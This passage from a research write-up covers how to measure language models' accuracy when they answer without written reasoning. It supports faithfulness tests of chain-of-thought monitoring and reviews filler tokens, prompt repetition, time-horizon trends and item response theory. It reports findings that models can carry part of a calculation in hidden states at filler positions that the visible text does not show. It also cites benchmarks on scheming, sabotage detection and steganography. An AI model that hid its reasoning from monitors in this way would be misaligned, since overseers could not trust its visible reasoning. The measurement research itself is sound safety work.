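2. Tell the model to answer at once with nothing but the number, and usually show it a few solved examples in that form.
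3. Begin the reply for the model with "Answer:", so that the likeliest continuation is a number. Researchers call this *prefilling*.
4. Sample replies and count the correct ones, or read the probability of the correct answer directly from the model's output.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) combined the first three steps and scored sampled answers. It tested 13 models on 1,000 products of four-digit numbers and 1,000 arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) used an empty reasoning block to suppress the reasoning of Kimi K2.5, an open model.

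Companies that sell access to closed models may not allow all of this. The interfaces for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 do not accept a prefilled reply. Testers can instead have the provider's software restrict the output to a fixed format, such as a single number. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) used such restrictions along with separate instructions for each benchmark.

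If a model's reasoning can't be turned off, the experimenter can only choose the lowest setting and check whether the model reasoned anyway. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up on OpenAI's newest flagship model, used low reasoning effort and an instruction to answer from recall. The interface reported zero hidden reasoning tokens in all 71,000 samples. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* also relies on the reported token count, and adds that Astra sometimes gets the hardest questions wrong, which would be odd if it were using unreported reasoning. Both checks are indirect, since outsiders can't verify the reported count.

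Reading probabilities avoids the need for hundreds of samples per item. In one forward pass, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the answer is a single letter, p0 is the probability of the correct letter. Suppose the model gives 3% to the correct letter, 3% to the other three letters together, and 94% to "Let", the start of a written solution. The raw p0 is then 3%, but it becomes 50% if the experimenter counts only the four letters. A low raw p0 may therefore show only that the model was about to do something other than answer.

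Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities can mislead too. When Baherwani and colleagues put digits of pi between the question and the answer, the average log-probability that Qwen3-235B gave to the correct product rose by 0.33, but its accuracy went from 70.3% to 69.8%. An item whose correct answer rises in probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 adds a lot to the average logarithm, but the model still almost never gets it right.

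### Reasoning that leaks into the answer

Models often write out their reasoning even when told to answer immediately. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to count and then answer, the models wrote out reasoning in roughly 60% and 90% of replies, respectively. The team discarded those replies, which keeps the reasoning out of the measurement. But models tend to break the instruction on harder problems, so the remaining replies come from an easier set of problems.

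The bias can be large. Suppose half the items are easy, with p0 = 0.9, and half are hard, with p0 = 0.1, so the true average is 0.5. If the model writes out reasoning on 20% of the easy items and 90% of the hard ones, the experimenter keeps 80 easy replies for every 10 hard ones. The measured average is

(80 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 90 ≈ 0.81.

Opus 4.5 accepts prefilling, so the team could compare two ways of measuring its accuracy on the arithmetic expressions. They first discarded 61% of its replies, and it scored 67.4% on the rest. When they instead prefilled the start of the answer, it almost never wrote out reasoning, and its score fell to about 58%. They could not run the same check on Opus 4.6.

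### The guessing floor

On multiple-choice questions, an experimenter can correct a model's average accuracy for lucky guesses. If a model solves a share k of the items and guesses evenly among m options on the rest, its average accuracy is

p0 = k + (1 − k)/m, so k = (m × p0 − 1)/(m − 1).

An accuracy of 40% with four options therefore corresponds to solving 20% of the items.

This correction works for averages but not for single items. Suppose a model always picks "A" on four-option questions when it doesn't know the answer. On items where A is correct, p0 is near 1, and on the others it is near 0, although the model can't solve any of them. About a quarter of the items would look too easy for the window, and three quarters would pass even a 1% cut. Shuffling the options between runs brings p0 to 25% on every item, which is closer to the truth but makes a 1% cut unusable.

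Questions with open numerical answers, like METR's, avoid the floor. But a long number such as 15,302,902 takes several tokens, and the model runs a forward pass for each. By the last digits, it has done more computation than a single-letter answer allows, and it has the earlier digits as input.

### Why measured p0 is a lower bound

Apart from leaks and lucky guesses, most measurement errors make p0 too low. A model that can do a calculation without writing it down may still fail because the format is unfamiliar. Ward and colleagues expect this especially of models trained to reason before answering, since they rarely have to answer briefly.

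Baherwani and colleagues found an extreme case in Qwen3.5-397B, an open model. It got 0.0% of the four-digit products right with no solved examples in the prompt, and 90.6% with ten. Through a commercial service, also with ten examples, it got 99.3% of the same products right. Depending on the setup, a researcher could therefore conclude that all of these products need written reasoning or that almost none do.

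If accuracy without reasoning (p0) is high and no reasoning leaked in, the model can answer without writing steps. A low p0 shows only that the model didn't do so with this prompt. Researchers have two simple ways to look for a higher p0, which are adding meaningless text before the answer and repeating the question.

*Filler tokens* are a fixed sequence, such as dots or "1 2 3 4 5", placed between the question and the answer. The sequence is the same for every question, so it carries no information about any of them, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute before answering. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that dots did not help their model. Ryan Greenblatt reported in 2025 and 2026 that newer models do benefit from filler tokens, without being trained to use them. In one of his results, cited by Brauer and colleagues, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy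 from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

Brauer and colleagues extended this to open models. One of their questions is "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", which requires the model to recall that he died at 35 and add the two numbers. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3, from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, and from 31% to 46% for Kimi K2.5. Filler placed before the question had no effect.

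A model's average accuracy can change little even when the items it can solve change. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, filler raised its accuracy only from 21% to 24%. About 9% of the questions went from wrong to right, so several percent must have gone from right to wrong. Some of these changes are due to chance, but the list of items in the window can change more than the average accuracy suggests.

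Baherwani and colleagues used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The table shows accuracy without reasoning for some of their models, and the change in percentage points when they added the filler.

| Model | Arithmetic (%) | Change with filler | Multiplication (%) | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | +0.1 | 98.5 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | +10.7 | 96.0 | +1.0 |
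| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | +11.2 | 71.8 | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | −1.8 | 70.6 | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | −0.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | +1.5 | 42.2 | −3.0 |

Discarded replies probably inflated their largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic. The standard errors suggest that the higher figure is based on only about 80 of the 1,000 problems and the lower one on about 410. The team notes that this bias may affect the result.

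Filler didn't improve Kimi K2.5's accuracy on these arithmetic expressions but raised it by 15 points on the systems of equations in the other study, so a test on one task can't rule out gains on another. The choice of filler also matters. Animal names cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model produced very long outputs instead of short answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra gained 12.4 points on competition mathematics with 500 counting tokens, but lost 14.2 points on a set of numerical questions about scheming with only ten counting tokens (both in accuracy corrected for guessing). A researcher looking for the highest p0 therefore has to try several kinds and lengths of filler.

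### What the model does with filler

Brauer and colleagues translated the internal states of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 at the filler positions into words and numbers to find out whether these gains come from hidden calculation. In the addition problems, the first recalled number tended to appear early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not.

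They also tested whether the answer depends on these states. They took pairs of questions with the same number to add but a different fact to recall, and copied the stored states at the filler positions from the first question into the second. With 100 dots as filler, the model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time. More often, the copying only made that answer more likely, raising it from about 96th to 11th place among the candidates. So the states at the dots carry part of the calculation, which the text doesn't show.

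Filler can also help for other reasons. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples, a counting sequence raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when they blocked the filler positions from attending to the question or anything else before them. The model can't have been multiplying at positions that had no access to the numbers. One possibility is that the extra tokens changed how it distributed its attention. This makes no difference to the measurement of p0, since the model gets more answers right without written steps either way.

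The plain measurement is too low, but how much that matters depends on the test. If an experimenter deletes a chain and makes the model answer at once, the relevant p0 is the one measured under those conditions, without filler. But to claim that a model *could not* have done a calculation without writing it down, the experimenter needs the highest p0 that any prompt can produce. During a real run, the model has hundreds of tokens of its own text between the question and the answer, and it may be able to use some of them as filler for a calculation that it never mentions. Baherwani and colleagues did not test ordinary reasoning text as filler, so the size of this effect remains an open question.

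### Repeating the question

A language model processes text from left to right, so if the answer options come before the question, it processes them without access to the question. If the prompt is repeated, the model can use the entire first copy when processing each part of the second.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared single and repeated prompts on 70 combinations of model and benchmark, with reasoning off. Repeated prompts did better on 47 and worse on none. On one task made for the study, repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97%, so a researcher could have put p0 near either end of the scale for the same items by choosing whether to repeat the prompt. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, whereas dots did help in Brauer and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different models and tasks,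 so these results don't necessarily conflict.

Repeating the question does not help every model. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found an improvement for a GPT model with reasoning off but none for Claude Haiku. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repetition raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy by 3.1 points on average when the model was prompted to answer directly, but by only 0.7 points with default prompts. The default prompts probably let the model write some steps first. If so, repetition helps mainly when the model cannot go back over the question in writing. It then raises p0 more than p1, and an experimenter who leaves it out will overstate the reasoning gain.

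### The map of reasoning gains

The accuracies reported by Baherwani and colleagues show that models can't be ranked on a single scale of ability to answer without reasoning. Kimi K2.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on multiplication (92.0% to 71.8%) but lower on arithmetic expressions (23.4% to 45.8%). The Qwen3.5 results suggest that the commercial services that ran the models may have affected some of these figures, but the two gaps are large and in opposite directions.

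Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models with five kinds of complex hint, and the results show these differences in more detail. Each kind had three levels of intended difficulty, as in these examples.

| Kind of hint | Example at the first level | Example at the third level |
|---|---|---|
| Letter arithmetic | (X + D) mod 4 | (D × V + X) mod 4 |
| Multiplication | (381 × 350) mod 4 | (42,098 × 4,657) mod 4 |
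| Repeated rule | apply a formula 3 times | apply a formula 8 times |
| Deduction | not A; odd position | at most 3rd; at least 2nd; odd position |
| Indirection | work out (D + V) mod 4, then look up that position in a list | the same with (R × N + H) mod 4 |

Most models needed reasoning to decode the multiplication hints. Claude Opus 4.8 could usually decode them without it, since reasoning raised its accuracy by at most 0.12. GPT-5.5 was in between, with gains of 0.44 to 0.56. Most models solved the deduction hints without reasoning, but gpt-oss-120b needed it, as did OLMo3-32B at the second and third levels. A researcher who chose multiplication hints because most models need reasoning to decode them would therefore have an unsuitable test for Opus 4.8.

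The intended levels predicted difficulty poorly. Reasoning gains did not rise steadily from the first level to the third, and for most models p0 was about the same at all three levels of a given kind.

The multiplication examples suggest one reason. The hint requires only the remainder after division by 4, which depends on the last two digits of each number. In (4,657 × 3,286) mod 4, the second-level example, 57 leaves a remainder of 1 and 86 leaves 2, so the product leaves 2 and the hint points to option C. All the levels are equally easy for a model that uses this shortcut, and Opus 4.8 may have used it instead of multiplying the full numbers. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B became less accurate as the numbers grew, which is consistent with trying to calculate the whole product.

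The repeated rule has no such obvious shortcut, and each step needs the result of the one before. In the first-level example, the model starts with 3, multiplies by 83, adds 15 and takes the remainder after division by 97. It does this three times, getting 70, then 5, then 42, and 42 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4.

In all three deduction examples, only option C is possible, and the constraint added in the third rules out nothing new. Yet OLMo3-32B's accuracy without reasoning fell from 0.83 at the first level to 0.28 at the second and 0.04 at the third. Blind guessing would give 0.25, so at the third level the model leaned towards a wrong option or often gave no usable answer. If it leaned towards a wrong option, the hints would meet a strict cutoff for low accuracy only because of that bias.

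### Counting the steps is not enough

A researcher might try to predict p0 by counting the steps an item requires. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning off on questions that require combining several facts. "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" takes two such steps, or *hops*. In one version, the model had to recall the facts, and the team kept a question only if the model could answer each step separately. In another, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains as decoys. A third version listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked the model to name a point exactly two connections from a given one.

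For DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, the results with two hops were:

| Two-hop question | Accuracy without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|
| Facts stated in the prompt | 100 |
| Facts recalled from memory | 37–64 |
| Point in a random network | 9–40 |

All three kinds are two-hop items, but the first is entirely outside the window and the third may be largely inside it. The network question is harder partly because the model has to rule out points that are also direct neighbours.

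Adding hops makes each kind of question harder. At four or more hops, the models correctly answered at most 12% of the questions from memory. With the facts in the prompt, they got at least 94% right at three hops, and Kimi got 58% right at five and 29% at six. So an experimenter can use the number of hops to order items of one kind by difficulty, but has to measure where the window begins for each kind and each model.

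### How the window moves as models improve

Ward and colleagues, whose study builds on Greenblatt's earlier work, estimated how fast p0 is rising. They ran 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks without reasoning. Their measure is the *50% time horizon*, the time a person typically needs for problems that the model gets right half the time. They fit a falling curve to accuracy against the logarithm of human time. In its simplest form,

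p0(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The horizon had doubled every 373 days on average, with an interval from 167 to 691 days. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

The human times are a weak point. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the team timed people in small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated how long a person would need, after seeing examples of real times. If the errors in those estimates vary with difficulty, the horizon will be wrong. The team allowed for errors in the times when calculating the intervals, and found a broadly similar trend using only the questions with measured times.

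They also used a second scale that doesn't depend on human times. It rates each problem by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it in eight attempts. On this scale, the doubling time was 437 days, and GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens. But the scale leaves out every problem that o3-mini failed in all eight attempts, and those problems matter most for newer models.

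GPT-6 Astra soon exceeded the projection. The follow-up study estimated the model's horizon at between eight minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

The estimate for Astra depends heavily on an assumption about long problems. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and there were too few long problems to show where its accuracy drops. A direct fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would get all of them wrong, and got 19 minutes. A commenter on the post objected that Astra might well solve half of the real problems that take two to four hours, and that the data support little more than "somewhere north of 8 minutes". The objection is strong, because the team assumed the results for the longest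 problems.

Even a well-measured horizon would not be enough to choose test items. Accuracy falls slowly as the time a person needs increases. With the 19-minute horizon and the fitted slope b of 0.554, the formula puts p0 at 20% for problems that take a person nearly four hours, and at 1% only beyond 1,200 hours, which is absurd as a forecast. Accuracy also depends on the kind of problem. At any given length, Astra solves some kinds without reasoning and fails others. Its horizon on individual benchmarks ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage from an agent's actions.

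Accuracy with reasoning has been rising too. Ward and colleagues cite a doubling time of 182 days for time horizons on software tasks with reasoning, about half the doubling time they found without reasoning. The two trends come from different tasks, but they suggest that, at least until Astra, the window gained hard problems faster than it lost easy ones.

A fixed set of items can only lose its easy end. How many can remain follows from the average. Let A be a model's average accuracy without reasoning, c the low cut, and f the share of items with p0 below c. Those items contribute less than c each to the average and the others at most 1, so A ≤ f × c + (1 − f), and therefore

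f ≤ (1 − A)/(1 − c).

The next table applies this with a cut of 1% to accuracies from the Astra study.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5, average p0 (%) | Astra, average p0 (%) | GPT-5.5, most items below the cut (%) | Astra, most items below the cut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63 | 100 | 37 | 0 |
| GSM1k (grade-school word problems) | 84 | 97 | 16 | 3 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract grid puzzles) | 28 | 92 | 73 | 8 |
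| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 | 36 | 11 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 | 62 | 23 |
| KenKen | 3 | 15 | 98 | 86 |

These are upper limits, and the real numbers are probably much smaller. GPQA is multiple choice, so guessing alone would keep accuracy above the cutoff on many of the unsolved questions. Usable questions must also have a high p1. Of the GPQA questions that Astra gets wrong without reasoning, it will still get some wrong with reasoning, and some may have an incorrect answer key. A set with dozens of usable questions for GPT-5.5 could have only a handful for Astra.

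The change also varies by task. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, average accuracy rose by 64 points on ARC-AGI-1 and by 12 on KenKen, but fell by 5 on a small set of questions about steganography (hiding messages). A researcher therefore can't adjust the difficulty of the whole set by a fixed amount.

Program-generated items are easier to replace. Baherwani and colleagues chose four-digit multiplication because most models got more than 90% of three-digit products right without reasoning, while five-digit products were too hard for the leading models, whose accuracy fell below the window's lower cutoff. But GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of the four-digit products right, so testing that model would require a new search with longer numbers.

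## Item response theory with two abilities per model

A researcher can find a model's usable window by running the model many times on every item, with and without reasoning, but has to repeat this for each new model. Item response theory (IRT) could shorten the work. It estimates each item's difficulty from earlier models' answers and the new model's ability from a short test, then uses both to predict the new model's accuracy on items it hasn't tried.

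### Ability, difficulty, discrimination and guessing

Psychometricians developed IRT for examinations in which candidates may answer different questions. It puts candidates and questions on one scale. A candidate has an ability θ, an item has a difficulty b, and in the simplest version only the difference between them matters:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

This is the *one-parameter logistic* curve, or Rasch model. A candidate whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

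On some items a little more ability makes a big difference, and on others it makes hardly any. The *two-parameter* curve, which Allan Birnbaum set out in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968), therefore gives each item a *discrimination* a, which controls how steeply the curve rises:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The *three-parameter* curve adds a guessing floor c, the chance that a candidate with no ability at all still gets the item right:

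P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Frederic Lord's *Applications of Item Response Theory to Practical Testing Problems* (1980) remains a standard reference on how test designers use these curves. The curves give the following chances for an item of difficulty 1.

| Ability | a = 0.5, no guessing (%) | a = 1.5, no guessing (%) | a = 1.5, c = 0.25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 18 | 39 |
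| 1 | 50 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 62 | 82 | 86 |

To fit the two-parameter curve, a researcher starts with a table of N models' right and wrong answers to M items. Software then searches for the N abilities, M difficulties and M discriminations that make those answers most probable. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, did this with 1,000 open models and the 14,042 questions of MMLU. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers often set the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

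The number of parameters an item needs depends on the data. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the curves to answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. The assumption that all items discriminate equally failed on all eight benchmarks, and adding a guessing floor improved the fit on only one. But those benchmarks score written replies, so the result doesn't justify ignoring guessing on multiple-choice questions.

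### Shorter benchmarks

Researchers have so far used IRT on language models mostly to make benchmarks cheaper to run. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) took the published results of 395 models, fitted item parameters on three quarters of the models and kept the rest for testing. They grouped items with similar parameters, picked one item from each group and weighted it by the group's size. Using 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, they predicted a held-out model's accuracy on the whole set with an average error of about 2%.

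In that design, every model answers the same 100 questions. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues instead used *adaptive testing*, which picks each question based on how the model did on earlier ones. They fitted the item parameters on 102 models, then followed six other models through their training. They checked the results by using scores on one benchmark to predict how models would rank on another that tests the same skill. The table shows how many places the predictions were off on average.

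| Items per benchmark | Random items, plain accuracy | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive items, IRT ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled questions, because they usually have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

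Adaptive item selection has less advantage over random selection as tests get longer. On three of their safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the full score with 18 to 34% less error from about ten adaptively chosen items than from ten random ones. Using about ten adaptive items cost 97 to 99% less than running the full benchmark. With 50 items, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

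*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) gets more information from each multiple-choice question by recording which wrong option a model chose. The model ranking from its 41 most informative questions had a Kendall correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from the full set, which was 770 times larger.

These figures all concern average scores or rankings. An average can be accurate even when the predictions for single items are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A faithfulness test needs p0 and p1 for particular items, so an average error of 2% is only weak support for using IRT to choose those items.

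### A window between two abilities

The natural way to include reasoning in IRT is to give each model two abilities, θ0 when it must answer immediately and θ1 when it is allowed to reason first. Each item still has one difficulty and one discrimination.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, come closest to the two-ability construction. They gave eleven open models 1,040 planning problems under three conditions: answering directly, writing a chain of thought, and working in an agent program that let the model keep notes in files. They estimated a separate ability for each model under each condition. Their simplest statistical model is the two-ability construction with every discrimination set to 1, plus a third ability for the condition with notes. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also estimates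 two abilities for each model in each scientific environment, but from separate sets of questions, one on knowledge and one on reasoning.

None of these studies used the abilities to choose items for faithfulness tests. The example below uses invented abilities to show how that could work.

Take cuts of 0.2 and 0.8 and no guessing. The low cut requires

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ0 − b))) < 0.2.

The odds of a correct answer must therefore be below 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The logarithm of the odds is a(θ0 − b), and ln(1/4) = −1.386, so

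b > θ0 + 1.386/a.

The high cut requires odds above 4, which gives

b < θ1 − 1.386/a.

An item is in the window if its difficulty lies between these two limits. There can be such items only if

θ1 − θ0 > 2.77/a.

For a low cut L and a high cut H, if reasoning raises a model's ability by less than [ln((1 − L)/L) + ln(H/(1 − H))]/a, the window is empty, however many items the researcher collects.

Suppose a = 1.5, and a model has abilities 0 and 3. Since 1.386/1.5 = 0.92, its window runs from 0.92 to 3 − 0.92 = 2.08. A successor with abilities 1 and 4 gains as much from reasoning, but its window runs from 1.92 to 3.08. The windows overlap only from 1.92 to 2.08, about 13% of the width of each.

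The loss of items can be greater than that. If a researcher has 1,000 items whose difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 159 of them fall in the first model's window, about 26 in the successor's, and only 8 in both. The successor's window is just as wide, but it covers a range of difficulty where the collection has few items.

The next table keeps the abilities at 0 and 3 and changes the other quantities.

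| Cuts | Discrimination | Guessing floor | Window of difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.92 to 2.08 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 0.46 to 2.54 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | empty |
| 0.01 and 0.95 | 1.5 | 0 | empty |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 1.39 to 2.16 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.25 | empty |

The cuts of 0.01 and 0.95 are roughly those METR used for its hints. With a = 1.5, the two abilities must differ by at least 5.03 to meet them. METR found plenty of hints that met them, which suggests that reasoning helps far more with decoding a puzzle than it does in this example.

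### What guessing does to the low cut

With a guessing floor, p0 can never fall below c. Four-option questions have a floor of about 0.25, so none of them can meet a low cut of 0.2. With ten options the floor is 0.1, and the formula for the low cut becomes

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(−a(θ0 − b))) < 0.2.

The fraction 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ0 − b))) must now be below 1/9 instead of 1/5, so the lower edge of the window rises from 0.92 to 1.39. The upper edge also rises slightly, because lucky guesses help the model score above the high cut. The window becomes about a third narrower.

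A researcher could allow for guessing by raising the low cut to 0.40, which on four-option questions corresponds to knowing the answer 20% of the time. That brings the items back into the window, but an unchanged answer after deletion would then favour "the model did not use its steps" by only 1/0.40 = 2.5 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 at a cut of 0.2.

Offering options can also make a problem easier in ways that a guessing floor doesn't capture, because checking candidate answers is a different problem from finding one. One of Huang and colleagues' tasks is to name an action that can never become possible in a planning problem. When the models had to write the answer themselves, they were right about 3% of the time. Blind guessing among four options would raise that to about 27%, but with options and a chain of thought they scored 69%.

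### Where adaptive testing aims

Adaptive testing chooses items that reveal the most about a model's ability. The usual measure is *Fisher information*, which for the two-parameter curve is

I = a² × P × (1 − P).

An item's Fisher information is largest, at a²/4, when the model's probability P of passing the item is 0.5. If the model is nearly certain to pass or fail, the tester could have predicted the result, so observing it adds little.

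A good item for a faithfulness test has a nearly predictable result in both conditions. If p0 = 0.1 and p1 = 0.9, P × (1 − P) is 0.09 in both conditions, which is 36% of its maximum of 0.25. The table shows three items with a = 1.5 for the model with abilities 0 and 3.

| Difficulty | p0 | p1 | Information about θ0 (% of peak) | Information about θ1 (% of peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 100 | 4 |
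| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 4 | 100 |

An adaptive test of θ0 converges on items with difficulty near 0, and an adaptive test of θ1 converges on items with difficulty near 3. Both values are outside the window of 0.92 to 2.08, so most of the items used to estimate the model's abilities are unsuitable for the later faithfulness test.

The tester still needs good estimates of both abilities, because an error in θ0 moves the lower edge of the window by the same amount. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1/√(total information). *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) stops its tests when the standard error reaches 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, using 30 to 500 items. With a = 1.5, each perfectly matched item adds 0.5625 to the total information, so a standard error of 0.3 requires at least 20 items and one of 0.1 requires 178. At 0.3, the 95% margin is ±0.59,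 about half the width of the example's window. If the tester used only items with p0 = 0.1 and p1 = 0.9, a standard error of 0.3 would require 55 items instead of 20.

### Whether one difficulty scale fits

The construction assumes that items rank in the same order of difficulty for every model, at least when discriminations are equal. The multiplication hints and logic puzzles in the previous section did not fit this assumption. Studies that fit IRT to larger collections of models provide mixed evidence for it.

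*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues for a single scale. Language models share a basic training objective, predicting text from the internet, and the paper hypothesizes that this source of ability outweighs the others. The results of Paquin and Jain partly support that. They split MMLU into science and mathematics subjects and everything else, and the two abilities correlated at 0.965 across models. A fit with two abilities still predicted unseen answers better than a fit with one. Even with so high a correlation, predicting one ability from the other typically gives an error of about 0.26 standard deviations, nearly as large as the error left by a 20-item test.

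Safety benchmarks fit a single scale much worse. One factor explained only 47% of the variation in abilities across the eight benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, and three factors explained 77%. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found evidence against a single factor even within HarmBench, one of those eight. This isn't surprising, since a model can reliably refuse harmful requests and still be untruthful, but it is a reason not to put hints, arithmetic and medical cases on one scale.

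The planning study is the most relevant because it varies reasoning. Huang and colleagues got the best balance of fit and simplicity from a model with two dimensions, in which the chance of success is a product:

P = [1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ − b₁)))] × [1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₂ − b₂)))].

Here the subscripts stand for two kinds of ability. The first is carrying out local steps, such as working out what an action changes. The second is searching through the situations that a sequence of actions could lead to. A model that is weak in one fails however strong it is in the other. On average, the first ability was 1.81 higher and the second 0.39 lower with a chain of thought than with direct answering.

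If an item depends only on the first ability and a model solves it 80% of the time with reasoning, the odds of success are 4. Without an ability gain of 1.81, the odds fall by a factor of e^1.81 ≈ 6.1, to about 0.65. That puts p0 at 40%, far above a low cut of 0.2, so this set of problems would have no usable window for a model with the average gain. Some planning problems may still be usable, because individual models may gain more and the fit gives every item the same slope. But the calculation shows that a chain of thought can raise overall accuracy without producing any item that suits a strict test.

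### Items that stand or fall together

IRT also assumes *local independence*, which means that once a model's ability is known, its success on one item gives no further information about its success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this assumption can fail even when a language model remembers nothing from one item to the next. Success on several items can depend on something they share besides general ability, for instance when they are paraphrases, draw on the same passage or can be solved with the same trick.

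With the multiplication hints, for example, a model that knows it needs only the last two digits of each number can decode all of them, so one success makes success on the rest almost certain. Suppose a tester gives a model 20 well-matched items with a = 1.5 and reports a standard error of 0.3. If the items come from four families and the model always passes or fails a family as a whole, the tester has only four independent results. The standard error is then 1/√(4 × 0.5625) = 0.67, and the 95% margin of ±1.3 is wider than the entire window.

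Benchmarks have this problem too. Paquin and Jain put MMLU's effective number of independent items closer to 57, its number of subjects, than to 14,042, its number of questions. A common check is Yen's Q3, which takes each result, subtracts the success rate predicted from the model's ability, and tests whether the remainders for different items are correlated. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) recommends Q3 but had not yet run it on its own items.

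### Too few models

With 1,000 models, item difficulties are very stable. Paquin and Jain fitted them separately on two random halves of 500 models each, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. But many of the models were near-copies of one another. The 1,000 entries included only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of model family and size, so the two halves contained many of the same families. This correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the difficulties hold for a new family.

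The studies of accuracy without reasoning in the previous section each covered between 11 and 15 models. Discrimination, *a*, is especially hard to estimate from so few. If an item perfectly separates the weaker models from the stronger ones, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of *a* increases without limit.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the severity of this problem by splitting their models into two halves. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured the discrimination of the same items in the second. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Priors that limit extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

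Overestimating an item's discrimination makes its window look wider than it is. If the fit gives an item a discrimination of 3, the window for abilities 0 and 3 runs from 0.46 to 2.54. If the true value is 68% of that, or 2.04, the window runs from 0.68 to 2.32. If it is 28%, or 0.84, the window is empty. Researchers who select the most discriminating items, as adaptive testing does, also select the items whose discrimination is most likely to be overestimated.

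*Every Wrong Answer Counts* reports useful item parameters from as few as five models. However, its method needs multiple-choice questions, which rule out a strict low accuracy cutoff because models can answer some of them correctly by guessing.

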